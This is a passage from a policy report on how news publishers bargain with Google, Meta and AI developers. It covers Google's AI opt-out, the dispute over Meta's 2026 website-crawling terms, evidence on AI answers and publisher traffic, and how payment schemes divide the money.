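Google's opt-out is now central to the case. In July 2026 the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire asking whether they would use the opt-out and what would influence their decision, with replies due by 28 August, according to a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026). The Commission also asked about the redesign Google announced in May, which combines AI Overviews and AI Mode in a single AI search. The replies could determine whether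 Google's offer resolves the Commission's concerns or the case ends in a fine.

The redesign matters because the opt-out protects only ordinary links. Stanciuc (2026), in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*, observes that publishers who opt out risk losing visibility on the part of the page that users increasingly see first. In the example above, a newspaper that opts out alone loses five of its 60 visits, or 8%. If the redesign left it with 20 visits from ordinary links and 30 from links inside AI answers, it would lose 60% of its visits by opting out alone. The opt-out would then be much harder to use, even if Google fully complied with the British rule.

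In late October, five French publishers' groups submitted evidence from the launch of AI Overviews in France on 22 July, according to *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026). The inquiry was still open then, and the Commission does not appear to have announced a decision since.

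## Meta's 2026 terms for using publishers' websites

The British rule applies only to Google. In October 2026 Meta announced new terms for business accounts on Facebook and Instagram, which almost every news publisher has. The first version would have let Meta copy publishers' own websites and train its products on the articles. Within three weeks a Norwegian court had suspended the terms, the CMA had opened an investigation, and Meta had put the change on hold. As of early December, Meta has not set a new start date.

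### What the clause covered

Businesses that manage a page, run advertisements or send marketing messages on Meta's services accept a contract called the Meta Commercial Terms. The current version dates from March 2024 and covers what a business posts or uploads. *Meta's new terms let it crawl business websites to train AI* (Rijo, 2026) compares it with the version due to take effect on 30 October and identifies a new paragraph about websites. Under that paragraph, businesses would authorise Meta to crawl pages "associated with your products or services", copy any content there and return periodically for updates. Meta could use the content to develop, improve and train its products.

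The terms did not define "associated with". A shoe shop might take the phrase to mean its product pages, but a newspaper's product is journalism, so the phrase could cover its whole site and archive. The clause also covered pages that became available through other users' activity on Meta's services. As Rijo points out, that could include websites the business doesn't own, and the terms did not explain how a business could give permission for those. Meta could also create "test credentials" to get access, which would have opened paywalled articles if they worked like a subscriber's password.

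The terms contained no opt-out, so a business that objected would have had to stop using Meta's business products.

### Product data or journalism

Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, broke the story on 15 October after asking three legal experts to read the terms. Heer (2026) reports in *Meta’s New Business Terms Appear to Supersede Opt-Outs for A.I. Training* that the experts thought Meta could use the wording to argue that it was allowed to scrape news sites and train AI on them. Heer suspected that Meta wanted protection from copyright suits, since American judges have disagreed about whether training is fair use. A company with the copyright owner's permission doesn't need to rely on fair use.

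Meta said the reports were false. Its spokesman Andy Stone wrote that the update would help Meta get accurate information about products for sale on other websites when it recommends ads and content, and was "not about scraping news sites". Meta also said it was not changing how it uses crawlers, according to *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (2026), an Associated Press story published by The Free Speech Center.

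Meta's explanation fits much of the text. Prices and stock change often, which would explain the repeat visits, and Meta was updating its product catalogue and advertising terms at the same time. But the clause didn't name product pages or exclude news, as one written for shopping data could have. Meta also pays several large publishers for articles to use in its AI assistant, so it has a known interest in news. This doesn't prove that the clause's drafters had newspapers in mind, since it applied to every business on the platforms. For publishers, the scope of the permission mattered more than the reason for it, because Meta could have found new uses for their content later.

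The Association of American Publishers argued that by asking for permission, Meta had implicitly admitted needing it. This is a weak legal argument, because companies often seek permission to avoid a lawsuit they expect to win. The association made a stronger point when it said that Meta was using its market power to compel consent from any business that connects to its platforms.

### Three changes in three weeks

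On 16 October Meta removed the word "train" and limited the permitted uses to "advertising and business products". Heer (2026) reports in *Meta Revises Its Commercial Terms of Service Again* that the legal experts still thought the terms allowed broad scraping and might override robots.txt, the file publishers use to refuse crawlers. MediaPolicy.ca argued in *Meta’s next content grab* (2026) that the new wording still implied a right to train. This is plausible, because developing an AI product normally involves training it. Limiting the uses to business products was probably the larger concession, since it seemed to exclude an assistant that answers the public's questions about the news. It did not exclude AI altogether, because Meta's advertising tools also use generative AI.

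Meta also promised in a press release to respect robots.txt, according to MediaPolicy.ca, but did not include this in the terms. It could have dropped the promise at any time and still had permission to crawl under the contract. The blog suspects that Meta left the promise out because including it would have cancelled much of what the clause gave the company.

The protests continued, with the News/Media Alliance (2026) calling the terms "outrageous and probably illegal". *Meta tweaks its new terms of service after backlash against scraping* (Bell, 2026) reported that other businesses were alarmed too. *Publishers, advertisers ask EU and U.K. regulators to suspend Meta terms* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reported that the Movement for an Open Web, a campaign group, had asked the European Commission and the CMA to suspend the terms before they took effect.

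On 23 October, after talks with the CMA, Meta moved the start date to 20 November. Rijo (2026) observed in *Meta delays website-crawling terms to Nov 20 after publisher complaints* that Meta's British preview page still gave the old date that evening.

On 28 October Stone wrote that Meta did not plan to change its policies "without a full consultation" with industry groups, and would delay the terms again if the consultation ran past 20 November. The CMA treated this as a pause, but publishers could not be sure. A week later, Brooker (2026), in *Meta ‘holding publishers over a barrel’, says News Media Association chief*, still reported that they had until 20 November to decide whether to leave Meta's platforms. According to Tameez (2026), in *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service*, Meta ended the uncertainty on 5 November by taking down the preview and announcing that none of the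 updated terms would take effect on 20 November.

### The Norwegian injunction

On 27 October, while the 20 November date still stood, the newspaper group Amedia announced that it and nine other Norwegian media groups had asked Oslo District Court to suspend the terms until a court could assess whether they were legal. The others included the public broadcaster NRK, its commercial rival TV 2 and the newspaper owner Schibsted, according to EconoTimes' *Norwegian Media Groups Seek Court Order Pausing Meta Terms* (2026). The Associated Press counted 180 companies behind the request, probably because each group owns many titles.

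Euronews' *Norwegian media sue Meta over plans to use their journalism for AI* (2026) reports that the publishers feared Meta would collect articles, images and videos from their sites without permission. Digital Journal's *Norway media take legal action to block Meta from using content* (2026) reports that Lene Eltvik Vindfeld, chair of the Norwegian Media Businesses' Association (MBL), said Meta was using media groups' investments to develop AI services that compete directly with those groups.

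The court granted a temporary injunction on 28 October, the day of Stone's pledge. MBL's *Norwegian Media Companies Prevail in Court Against Meta* (2026) credits the industry's decision to act collectively for the win. Vindfeld said the court had agreed that Meta was dominant in the relevant market and that the terms were unreasonable. This is the winning side's summary, and the court ruled within days of the request, so a full hearing could still go the other way. Still, the ruling is an early sign that a court may see these terms as a competition problem, whatever it thinks about copyright.

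The MBL was not satisfied with the postponement and made three demands. It wanted Meta to commit in the terms themselves to respecting publishers' refusals of scraping, to use journalism in AI products only under a separate, voluntary and paid agreement, and not to marginalise publishers on its social platforms for refusing to sign. The last demand resembles Britain's ban on retaliation by Google. If Meta accepted all three, publishers could refuse without being penalised, but they would have no assurance of payment because Meta could still decide not to license most publishers' work.

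### Britain's abuse-of-dominance case

On 30 October the CMA (2026) opened an investigation into whether the terms breach competition law. It is concerned that Meta could collect content from the websites of publishers and other businesses and use it in its own products, including AI features, without giving them a choice. The CMA must first decide whether Meta holds a dominant position in a relevant British market, and then whether the terms abuse that position. It has not decided either question. *CMA opens Meta investigation over use of publishers' content for AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Meta told Reuters there were "no grounds" for the investigation. Meta pointed out that it had already committed not to change the terms without consulting publishers.

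Dominance may be hard to prove, because Meta can point out that publishers also reach readers through search engines, YouTube, TikTok and their own apps. The CMA could reply that after Meta blocked Canadian outlets, other platforms replaced only a small part of the engagement they lost. News outlets that can't replace Facebook may have little choice about its terms.

The CMA is using a 1998 law because its newer powers mostly do not apply to Meta, which, unlike Google, does not have strategic market status. The News Media Association, which represents British newspapers, wants the government to support the CMA in using the newer law against Meta. Its chief executive, Theo Bamber, told Brooker that Meta was "holding news publishers over a barrel" and that delaying the terms was not a solution. The CMA's board will consider its next proposals for designation in spring 2027. In the meantime,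 the 1998 law lets the CMA impose interim measures to prevent significant damage.

The CMA is separately asking Meta about a new subscription service, Meta One. The Federation of Small Businesses has raised concerns about how the service could affect firms that post external links on Facebook and Instagram without subscribing. The same concern could apply to publishers that post links to their articles.

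### What has happened since

A Brazilian court has also issued a preliminary injunction against the terms in a case brought by media organisations, according to Tameez. In the United States, senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg asking him to withdraw the terms. The European Commission welcomed the postponement and noted that EU law requires "gatekeepers", its term for the largest platforms, to offer fair conditions to business users.

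On 18 November Meta announced that it would consult news organisations and others in three stages, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *メタ、商用利用規約の改定を保留したまま報道機関と協議 改定案は2027年初めに提示* (2026). Meta expects to show publishers and regulators a revised text in early 2027. New wording could therefore appear before the CMA's board has discussed which companies to consider next for designation.

The pause also left some crawling rights in place. Southern (2026) reports in *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* that Meta's existing advertising terms allow it to crawl advertisers' websites, including for training. A newspaper that buys Facebook ads to sell subscriptions may therefore have given Meta much of the permission that publishers protested against in October. This is consistent with Meta's statement that it was not changing how it uses crawlers, but it won't reassure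 publishers. The consultation will help publishers less if it covers only the paused documents.

### Facebook access as payment

Under the October terms, publishers would have had to give Meta rights to their websites in order to use Facebook and Instagram. Suppose, using invented figures, that a newspaper earns 30 a year from readers who come through Meta's services, and could sell Meta an AI licence for 10. It would let Meta use its articles for free and keep its accounts, because closing them to sell the licence would earn it less. A newspaper that earned only 5 through Meta's services would leave and sell the licence. Meta would therefore have got free content from the publishers that depended on it most. Most publishers would have had even less reason to leave, because Meta has bought licences from only a few, mostly large, companies.

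Some publishers left anyway. Brooker names two local newspapers, Fjell-Ljom in the Norwegian town of Røros and McKinley Park News in the United States. Two departures are weak evidence of what others would have done on 20 November. Most organised resistance came through courts, regulators and politicians, which let publishers object without giving up their readers on Facebook.

The threat of losing access would have been much weaker in Canada, where Meta has blocked news since 2023. Most Canadian online news outlets still have accounts, so the terms would have affected them. Meta could have crawled their sites, and in return they would have kept pages on which they can't post their articles. An outlet that doesn't advertise on Facebook would have lost little by closing its account.

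Meta has argued for years that it can do without news, and its Canadian platforms seem to support this. But it could still want news for its AI products, because an assistant answering a question about yesterday's vote needs somebody's report of it. Meta's evidence about Facebook is therefore a poor guide to what news is worth to those products, and the licences it has bought are a better one. On the broadest reading of the October wording, Meta would have had similar rights over thousands of other publishers' sites without paying them.

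## How far publishers and AI developers depend on each other

How much Meta or any other AI developer will pay for news depends on how much it would lose if talks failed, compared with how much the publisher would lose. Disputes over search and social media have tested this several times.

### Who could walk away

| Case | Could the platform avoid paying by dropping news? | Did it? | Who received money |
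|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's press publishers' law, 2013 | Yes, by dropping extracts | Google did, until publishers licensed them for free | No one |
| Spain's compulsory fee, 2014 | Yes | Google closed Google News there until 2022 | No one from Google News |
| France's press publishers' right, 2019 | Not easily after 2020, when the competition authority barred retaliation during talks | Google threatened to drop extracts | Publishers and agencies with agreements |
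| Australia's code, 2021 | Yes, by dropping all news | Facebook did, for about a week | 24 publishers or groups; Meta stopped renewing in 2024 |
| Canada's Online News Act, 2023 | Yes, by dropping all news | Meta did; Google stayed | 445 businesses, from Google only |
| California's agreement, 2024 | Yes; legislators dropped the bills | No | 214 newsrooms, from a fund shared with the state |
| Australia's levy, 2026 | No, the charge applies anyway | Not so far | No one yet |
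| Britain's rule on Google's AI answers, 2026 | It sets no payment to avoid | No | No one under the rule |
| AI licensing deals, since 2023 | Yes, by not signing or not renewing | Developers buy from a few publishers | Mostly large publishers |

Publishers typically lost about a tenth of their visits when a large service dropped their news. The risk to platforms varied more. A feed could do without news more easily than a search engine could, although Google found no short-run loss of revenue when it tested removing news.

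AI developers can drop one publisher and still use the others to answer questions about the news, an option that Australia's code would have denied to a designated platform.

### The bargain with an AI developer

In the invented example that opened this account, a platform gained 10 from a publisher's stories and the publisher gained 30 from the traffic, so an equal split would have made the publisher pay the platform. An AI answer sends the publisher far fewer readers. Suppose the developer still gains 10, but the publisher gains only 2. The deal adds 12, and an equal split gives each side 6, so the developer pays the publisher 4.

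That assumes the developer gets nothing without this publisher. Suppose instead that other sources already give the developer 9 of its 10. The deal now adds only 3, of which 1 goes to the developer and 2 to the publisher. Each side should end up 1.5 better off than without a deal. The publisher already gets 2 from the traffic, so it pays the developer 0.5.

In both versions, the developer pays half the difference between this publisher's value to the developer and the traffic's value to the publisher. The developer's total gain from news is 10 in both, so the payment falls from 4 to below zero only because the publisher has become easy to replace. In practice, no newspaper would pay to appear in a chatbot, so a negative payment probably means the developer uses the articles for free.

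AI answers can also take visits away from publishers. Suppose an answer takes away visits worth 5, so that the publisher loses 3 overall by appearing in it. If the developer cannot produce the answer without this publisher, it has to compensate the publisher and pays 6.5. But if the developer can write nearly the same answer from other sources, the publisher loses the 5 whether it agrees or not. The loss then does not affect the price, and the publisher again pays 0.5. Evidence that AI answers hurt publishers therefore does not show that developers need them, and predicting payment requires evidence of both.

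### How much of AI use concerns news

No developer has published a full breakdown of what people ask chatbots. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) classified 4.3 million public conversations with ChatGPT and other chatbots from 2023 to 2025 and found political content in 3.9% of them. This figure is only a rough guide to how often people ask about news, because Zu's definition of political content includes help with a benefits form or a complaint to an agency and leaves out sport and celebrities. The conversations also come from people who agreed to share them, so they are not a representative sample.

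ChatGPT receives about a million prompts a week about local news, according to *A Different Path on Local News* by Cohen, OpenAI's head of economic policy. Zu cites an OpenAI total of 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, which would make local news about one message in 18,000. National and international news must account for many more messages.

Demand is growing quickly from this low base. News-related prompts in ChatGPT rose by 212% between January 2024 and May 2025, against 5% for similar Google searches, according to data from the web-traffic firm Similarweb reported by The Decoder. ChatGPT use overall was also growing fast, so the increase is weak evidence that news takes up a larger share of its use. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a survey covering dozens of countries, found that 10% of people used chatbots for news every week, up from 7%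 a year earlier, but only 1% called them their main source.

Models do need new reporting to answer questions about current events. In *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) asked models from four companies about 2,267 Canadian news stories with web search switched off. The models showed at least partial knowledge in 76% of responses about stories from before their training ended. For later stories, only 11% of the cheaper models' responses and 7% of the flagship models' were accurate, and the researchers attributed much of this accuracy to invented accounts that happened to fit the stories. Developers fill the gap with grounding, but not consistently. The share of ChatGPT sessions that searched the web ranged from 15% to 66% between late 2024 and early 2026, according to data from the marketing company Semrush reported in MediaPost.

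### How replaceable a publisher is

The best evidence comes from *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks*, a study co-written by researchers at Microsoft, which pays for news according to use. The study broke articles about the war between the United States and Iran into single facts and comments, then looked at which ones appeared in answers to 1,974 search queries from one hour on 28 June 2026. On average, 35 publishers carried each fact that the answers cited, and only 10.5% of the facts came from a single publisher. Far fewer publishers carried each comment, 5.6 on average, and nearly half of the comments came from a single publisher.

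Wars are among the most heavily covered events, so these figures overstate how replaceable a publisher is on a planning dispute or a local trial. But the study's index held only the articles that the search engine had retrieved, and a fuller index would have shown more overlap.

Paywalls seem to do little to make reporting scarcer. Bridgman and Owen also asked the models about 140 recent articles with web search on. The answers covered enough of the reporting to reduce the need for the original in 64% of cases for paywalled articles and 70% for free ones. The models had usually found the same story elsewhere for free. AI answers also include few links to news sites. A 2025 study by the Pew Research Center found that news sites supplied 5% of the links in Google's AI summaries, the same as in ordinary results, while Wikipedia, Reddit and YouTube together supplied 15%, according to Business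 Today (2025). Being well known may help publishers less than it did in ordinary search, since *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) concludes that generative search favours niche sites over popular, established ones.

These measurements cover facts that have already been published. Once a newspaper has revealed that a minister took a bribe, 34 others can report it, and a developer can do without the first newspaper. If that newspaper had not investigated, though, there might have been nothing for any of them to report. So the developer needs someone to investigate, but it can get the facts without paying the newspaper that did.

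### What AI answers cost publishers

Chapekis and Lieb of Pew analysed the browsing records of 900 American adults from March 2025. People clicked an ordinary result in 8% of Google searches that showed an AI summary and in 15% of those that did not. They clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of the searches that showed one. The comparison exaggerates the effect of summaries if they mostly appear on searches that produce few clicks anyway, and Google does show them more often for questions that begin with "what", "why" or "how". Google has dismissed worries about lost traffic, according to Nolan (2025).

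*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 1,065 Americans installed a browser extension for two weeks. For one group the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up, and for another it changed nothing. On searches that triggered an overview, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks on ordinary results per search, 38% fewer than the 0.61 made when the extension hid it. Google showed overviews on about 42% of searches. If those searches would otherwise have drawn as many clicks as the rest, overviews removed about 16% of all clicks on ordinary results.

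Agarwal and Sen later revised their estimate of the fall to 39.8% and reported that links inside overviews produced about 8% of all clicks. They found no evidence for Google's claim that the remaining visits are of higher quality. They also think an opt-out won't recover the lost visits, because the answer will still appear.

The experiment covered every kind of website, but only on desktop computers. News may lose less because, according to the Reuters Institute, Google restricts overviews on breaking news and shows its Top Stories box instead. The estimates also depend heavily on the setting. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in German and French, whose readers did not yet have overviews by default. Search visits to the English versions fell by about 5%, or some 100 million a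 month. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, where overviews launched first, so the effect on readers who saw them was larger. An earlier estimate of about 15% is still cited, for example in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026).

Publishers' own figures also show declines in search traffic and revenue, but they can't isolate the cause. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* cites a survey of premium publishers whose median Google search traffic fell by 10% year on year over eight weeks in mid-2025. Search fell from about 16% to 10% of publishers' traffic as AI overviews spread to more than 100 countries, according to figures from the analytics company Chartbeat in PPC Land (2026). In Britain, digital publishers' revenue fell by 4.6% in the first quarter of 2026, and their association blamed lost search visits, The Media Leader reported. Google also changed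 its ranking system during these years, which could account for some of the fall.

In the experiment, hiding Google's overviews did not change how often people searched or clicked on advertisements, or how satisfied they were. Agarwal and Sen therefore detected no benefit to Google over two weeks from a feature that does publishers so much harm. Google may value overviews as a way to keep people from moving to ChatGPT, but that effect would take longer to appear.

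### Visits returned and pages crawled

Chatbots send publishers few readers. AI apps supplied 0.05% of outside referrals to European publishers in the first half of 2026 and 0.16% to North American ones, according to Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds*. The data come from TollBit, which charges crawlers on publishers' behalf, and cover 3,906 publishers. European sites received one reader from AI apps for every 179 visits by AI bots, and the number of bot visits per reader rose from 150 in the first quarter to 227 in the second. The ratio for North American sites was more than three times better. Cloudflare and the security company DataDome told Digiday that their own data did not show the same gap between the continents.

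A ratio like this shows how lopsided the exchange is, but not what the articles are worth. A bot may fetch a page for training, to answer one user's question, or for output that no one reads. Two visits can be worth very different amounts of money to a developer.

Readers say they click through from chatbots to news sources more often than traffic data suggest. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 4% of all respondents said they always or often did so, compared with 19% from search and 17% from social media. Only 9% used chatbots for news at all, so nearly half of those who did said they always or often clicked through. Similarweb's data, as reported by The Decoder, show that visits to news sites from ChatGPT rose to about 25 million, while visits from ordinary search fell from more than 2.3 billion to under 1.7 billion.

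Some publishers may still gain from being in AI products. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, found that about 75% of top publishers had blocked AI crawlers, and that visits to those publishers fell by about 7% within six weeks of the block. The data end in May 2024, before AI overviews launched. Chatbots sent publishers hardly any visits then, so lost referrals can't explain the fall. Zhao and Berman suggest that publishers lost exposure when chatbots stopped mentioning them. But 7% seems a large effect for the chatbots of 2023, and the estimate for human readers alone was imprecise.

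A publisher's refusal to give access also matters only if it keeps AI developers out. In the last quarter of 2025, 30% of visits by AI bots went against instructions in robots.txt, as did 42% of visits by the OpenAI agent that fetches pages for users, according to TollBit data in Digiday. If a developer can get the page anyway, the publisher has nothing to withhold and must rely on the courts.

### Like Meta, like Google, or like neither

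The evidence on demand for news favours the view that developers will behave like Meta. News is a small share of what people ask about, most facts are available from many publishers, and a developer that faced a costly law in one country could stop fetching news there. OpenAI has already gone without Danish publishers. In June, Varun Shetty, its vice president of media partnerships, said it had no plans to share advertising revenue with publishers (Tobitt, 2026, *OpenAI not planning to share advertising revenue with publishers*). He added that he did not see traffic as the "core value" for publishers in ChatGPT's search, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Exec Says Ad Revenue Won't Be Shared With Publishers*.

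A chatbot resembles a search engine more than a social media feed, and its users can take an unanswered question to a rival within seconds. Google faced less competition in search and still kept linking to news in Canada. This comparison is weak because Google paid to avoid compulsory bargaining, which no developer faces over AI answers.

Without such a law, developers are more likely to keep answering questions about the news, license a few publishers with well-known names or live data, and take the rest from free sources than to follow either company's example. They have done this since 2023, and the evidence on duplicated facts explains why it works.

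A law that covered every publisher would change this, because a developer could no longer replace a publisher that asked for money with one that didn't. Large developers would then probably pay in big markets, as Google did, and withdraw news in some small ones, as Meta did. But withdrawal would be a weaker threat than it was in 2023. If ChatGPT stopped using news, a typical publisher would lose a fraction of one percent of its referrals. Google is the exception, because publishers can't do without its search traffic.

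### The case for an AI bargaining code

The strongest argument for a code is that publishers could get far more by bargaining together than separately. Suppose ten publishers supply a developer with all its news, which is worth 10. Losing any one of them would reduce that value by only 0.2, because the other nine carry nearly the same facts. Leaving traffic aside, if each side gets half the value at stake, publishers bargaining alone would get 0.1 each, or 1 in total. Bargaining as a group, they would get 5. Sulzberger, who publishes The New York Times, told a news congress in 2026 that the profession had been "too quiet, too passive and too fragmented" (*AI, journalism and the uncertain future of the public square*). A code can authorise joint bargaining, which in many countries would otherwise risk breaking competition law, and forbid the developer to make a separate deal with one member.

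Supporters also argue that codes work faster than lawsuits and have a good track record. The Asset published an argument for codes on both grounds, and *Australia may again show how to get tech giants to pay* (Dudley, 2026) credits Australia's code with saving newsroom jobs.

The main difficulty is deciding what to measure. In the policy brief that accompanies *AI News Audit*, Owen and Bridgman (2026) want Canada to consider extending the Online News Act to AI companies, but they accept that this would not be a simple amendment. The Act prices access to news, and nobody has an equivalent measure for reporting that a model has absorbed. The brief gives Google's C$100 million payment as a reference point for scale. Final-offer arbitration would avoid the need for an exact value, but the arbitrator would still need the developer's usage data.

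Owen and Bridgman also describe a statutory licence, under which the law permits the use, requires payment and sets rates centrally. Small publishers would not have to negotiate, but they would lose their right to refuse. In May the EU Court treated the right to refuse as essential to the press publishers' right, so Europe could not simply replace the press publishers' right with a statutory licence.

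### The case for copyright licensing alone

Copyright leaves the decision with each publisher. A newspaper can keep its archive out of every model, or allow free use to attract readers. No regulator has to decide who counts as a news business or which developers are large enough to be covered, and novelists and photographers get the same protection as reporters. The licensing market is already substantial. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) puts the number of deals between rights holders and AI companies at about 280 by April 2026, across all kinds of content.

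Publisher collectives like Denmark's could spare AI developers hundreds of thousands of separate contracts, and the Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies* reports that some people want the whole news industry to license this way. Governments could also strengthen publishers' refusals without setting prices. The IAB (2026), the American advertising industry's trade body, has drafted a bill on large-scale scraping for that purpose.

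The value of a publisher's right to refuse depends on how much the AI developer would lose, and for most reported facts it would lose almost nothing. Copyright doesn't protect facts in any case. Stronger rights would therefore help columnists, reviewers and publishers of long investigations more than a newspaper that breaks a story in 300 words. They could also lead publishers to restrict access to more of their work. *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War*, by Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group that wants to preserve fair use, warns that the dispute may produce a more closed internet.

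### The case for leaving it to the market

The best argument for leaving the matter to the market rests on the same evidence of duplication. If 35 publishers carry a fact, a law that pays all of them mostly rewards repetition, whereas a free market pays for scarce material such as live election data, specialist archives and distinctive commentary. Google takes this position, saying that deals for "specialised, non-public" content are the most likely to last, according to Press Gazette.

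AI developers also have a reason to keep publishers in business. An essay from Brookings, a Washington think tank, argues that AI systems get worse if the supply of good human writing fails, and that publishers underuse this leverage. Cohen, writing from OpenAI's side, says journalism makes ChatGPT more useful. OpenAI funds local reporting at Axios, which planned to reach 43 American communities in 2026. Leaving the market alone would avoid the news blocks and trade disputes that followed the news bargaining laws in Canada and Australia.

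AI developers draw on the same supply of news. If OpenAI pays for an investigation, Google and Anthropic can report its findings the next day, so each developer would rather that another one paid. *When Search Eats the Web* models a body of web text that shrinks and deteriorates as several AI search engines compete to draw on it. Competition makes an assistant without news less attractive, but it doesn't make any single developer responsible for funding the reporting.

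So far, the erosion appears more clearly in models than in data from newsrooms. Zhao and Berman found that editorial jobs made up a larger share of publishers' job postings after ChatGPT launched. But that share can rise even if there are fewer jobs overall, and much of the decline in search traffic came after the launch.

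## Who gains from the payments, and whether they pay for journalism

Payments to publishers do not necessarily fund journalism. The Australian news companies that took money from Google and Meta could spend it on reporters, dividends or debt, and the law did not require them to disclose how they spent it.

### What to count

The simplest measure of a news system's health is the number of working journalists. *Changing journalists' occupations*, an analysis of Australian census data, found 19% fewer journalists in 2021 than in 2011, and half as many in print. Over the same decade, a catch-all category, "journalists not further defined", grew by 39%. It includes many people outside traditional journalism roles, who tend to be younger, earn less and work part-time. The size of the decline therefore depends on who counts as a journalist.

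The census is also badly timed for judging the 2021 code. Australia held one in August 2021, five months after the code took effect, and the next in August 2026. Publishers had already signed many of their deals by the first census, and their deals with Meta had expired by the second.

Union figures are more current, but they count cumulative job losses. The Australian journalists' union says more than 19,500 journalists have lost their jobs since 2008, according to the trade site HR Leader. That total doesn't fall when someone finds a new job, so it overstates the decline.

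Researchers usually measure local coverage by counting closures. April Lindgren, a Canadian journalism scholar, has recorded 529 closures in 351 communities since 2008, according to New Canadian Media's *A new study examines the consequences of taxpayer-funded journalism*. But a paper can stay open and cover very little. By 2020, the paper in Wingham, Ontario, had moved its office out of town and had one reporter covering the community.

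Ownership matters too, because the variety of news outlets can shrink even when the national number of journalists holds steady. Cokley, Chen and colleagues (2025), who track journalism employment in Australia and New Zealand, found that large Australian organisations had expanded while many tiny ventures, mostly online, had disappeared.

### Jobs in Australia

The most direct attempt to measure the code's effect is *Effect of news media bargaining code on journalism employment*, a report by Browne and Grudnoff for the Australia Institute, a think tank. It counted advertisements for journalists on SEEK, a large Australian job site, and found that the number under the code was 46% above the pre-pandemic average. Browne and Grudnoff used this proxy because the big media companies had not released the data needed to count extra journalists directly.

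The figure probably overstates the code's effect. Australian employers of all kinds advertised heavily as the economy reopened after the pandemic, and an advertisement may be for a replacement rather than a new job. A better test would compare the rise in advertisements for journalists with the rise for similar occupations.

Nguyen and Keefe (2024), in *News feeds are no longer free*, ran an event study, which compares a company's share price around an announcement with the price expected from movements in the wider market. News companies' shares rose overall in response to the code, which benefited their owners. Large companies gained more in total value, but smaller ones gained more in percentage terms. Investors evidently expected the code to make media companies more profitable, but higher profits don't necessarily lead to more journalism.

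Meta's withdrawal in 2024 is a rough test in the other direction. The three big commercial publishers cut about 450 jobs when they stood to lose payments worth about A$70 million a year across the industry. That is about A$156,000 per job, a plausible cost for a journalist with overheads. But the three companies received only part of the A$70 million, and advertising was weak that year, so the lost payments probably explain only some of the cuts. Opposition senator Henderson, in *Labor's news bargaining shambles fuels shock media job losses*, also blames the end of the code's payments for up to 300 job cuts at Southern Cross Media. Her party passed the code, and outsiders can't test the claim without knowing what the company was paid.

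A researcher who knew each publisher's payments and staff numbers by year could compare newsrooms that got deals with similar ones that did not, but the contracts are secret.

### Jobs in Canada

Canada publishes what each outlet receives from Google, but has little evidence of what the money has achieved. In 2025 an auditor told the CRTC in a status report that it was too early for a full assessment. Outlets had only just received part of the money, the collective had asked them for little more than their hours and type of business, and nobody had surveyed them about the money's effect. According to *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants* (Geist, 2026), some recipients told the auditor for the next report, published in October 2026, that their income had been higher when social media still carried their stories, so for them Google's money has not made up for Meta's block.

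Canada's method of counting journalists makes the effect on jobs harder to see. The collective bases payments on staff numbers from an earlier year, so the first payments, in March 2025, used numbers from 2023. A publisher that cut a tenth of its newsroom in 2024 still received money for the people it had let go.

Outsiders can use the formula to estimate headcounts. *A government that 'gets it'* (Scire, 2026) reports that publishers received around C$17,000 per journalist in 2026 from a pool of C$63 million, so they must have claimed about 3,700 journalists. The collective's early estimate implied 4,500. The collective had since rejected claims for freelancers and corrected overstated hours, so the drop doesn't mean that 800 people lost their jobs.

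Payments can also rise without new reporting. Postmedia received C$10.3 million in 2026, according to Legree, and about C$16.9 million over two years, so its payment rose by more than half. Much of the increase probably came from its purchase of the SaltWire newspapers in 2024.

The size of the original problem is disputed. *Greatly Exaggerated in Canada* (2021), an article in the Canadian Journal of Communication, argues that the government based its 2019 subsidies of C$595 million on questionable data. According to the article, publishers' financial losses were exaggerated, and a university project's data differed sharply from the industry's annual counts. If the size of the problem is uncertain, any estimate of how many jobs the money saved is uncertain too.

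### How each scheme divides the money

| Scheme | How it divides the money | Who has gained most |
|---|---|---|
| Deals under Australia's 2021 code | Platforms choose partners and negotiate sums | Three companies, with an estimated three-quarters of Google's money |
| Google's fund in Canada | By journalists employed, with caps for broadcasters | Postmedia, Bell, Corus and The Globe and Mail, with about 30% in 2026 |
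| Australia's Journalism Assistance Fund | A$39,000 per journalist over three years | Nine, with 22% |
| Australia's levy fund | By editorial staff, with a bonus for small and regional outlets | No payments yet |
| California's fund | Grants of US$20,000–250,000 | Small newsrooms |
| AI licensing deals | Developers choose partners and negotiate sums | Large publishers, mostly in English |

Private deals concentrate the money most. Payment by headcount spreads it more widely, but still gives the largest sums to the largest employers. The Journalism Assistance Fund, a government grant programme, distributed A$74.6 million to 185 publishers in July 2026, according to AdNews' *Nine pockets $16 million of government journalism grant* (2026). Nine received just over A$16 million, a day after announcing 30 redundancies. Seven Network and West Australian Newspapers, which share an owner, received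 A$9.7 million between them. Independent sites did better than under private deals. The lifestyle site Man of Many, for example, received A$369,000. The comparison with the code is imperfect because none of the three largest grants went to News Corp, which received the most money from Google.

A bonus for small outlets can have only a modest effect. In an invented example, a fund of A$10 million covers one chain with 800 journalists and 40 local papers with five each. If the money is divided by headcount, the chain gets A$8 million and each local paper gets A$50,000. If each local journalist counts as 1.2, as in Australia's levy fund, each paper gets about A$57,700. That is 15% more, but the extra A$7,700 wouldn't pay for a sixth reporter. The chain's share falls by about 4%.

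### Propping up incumbents

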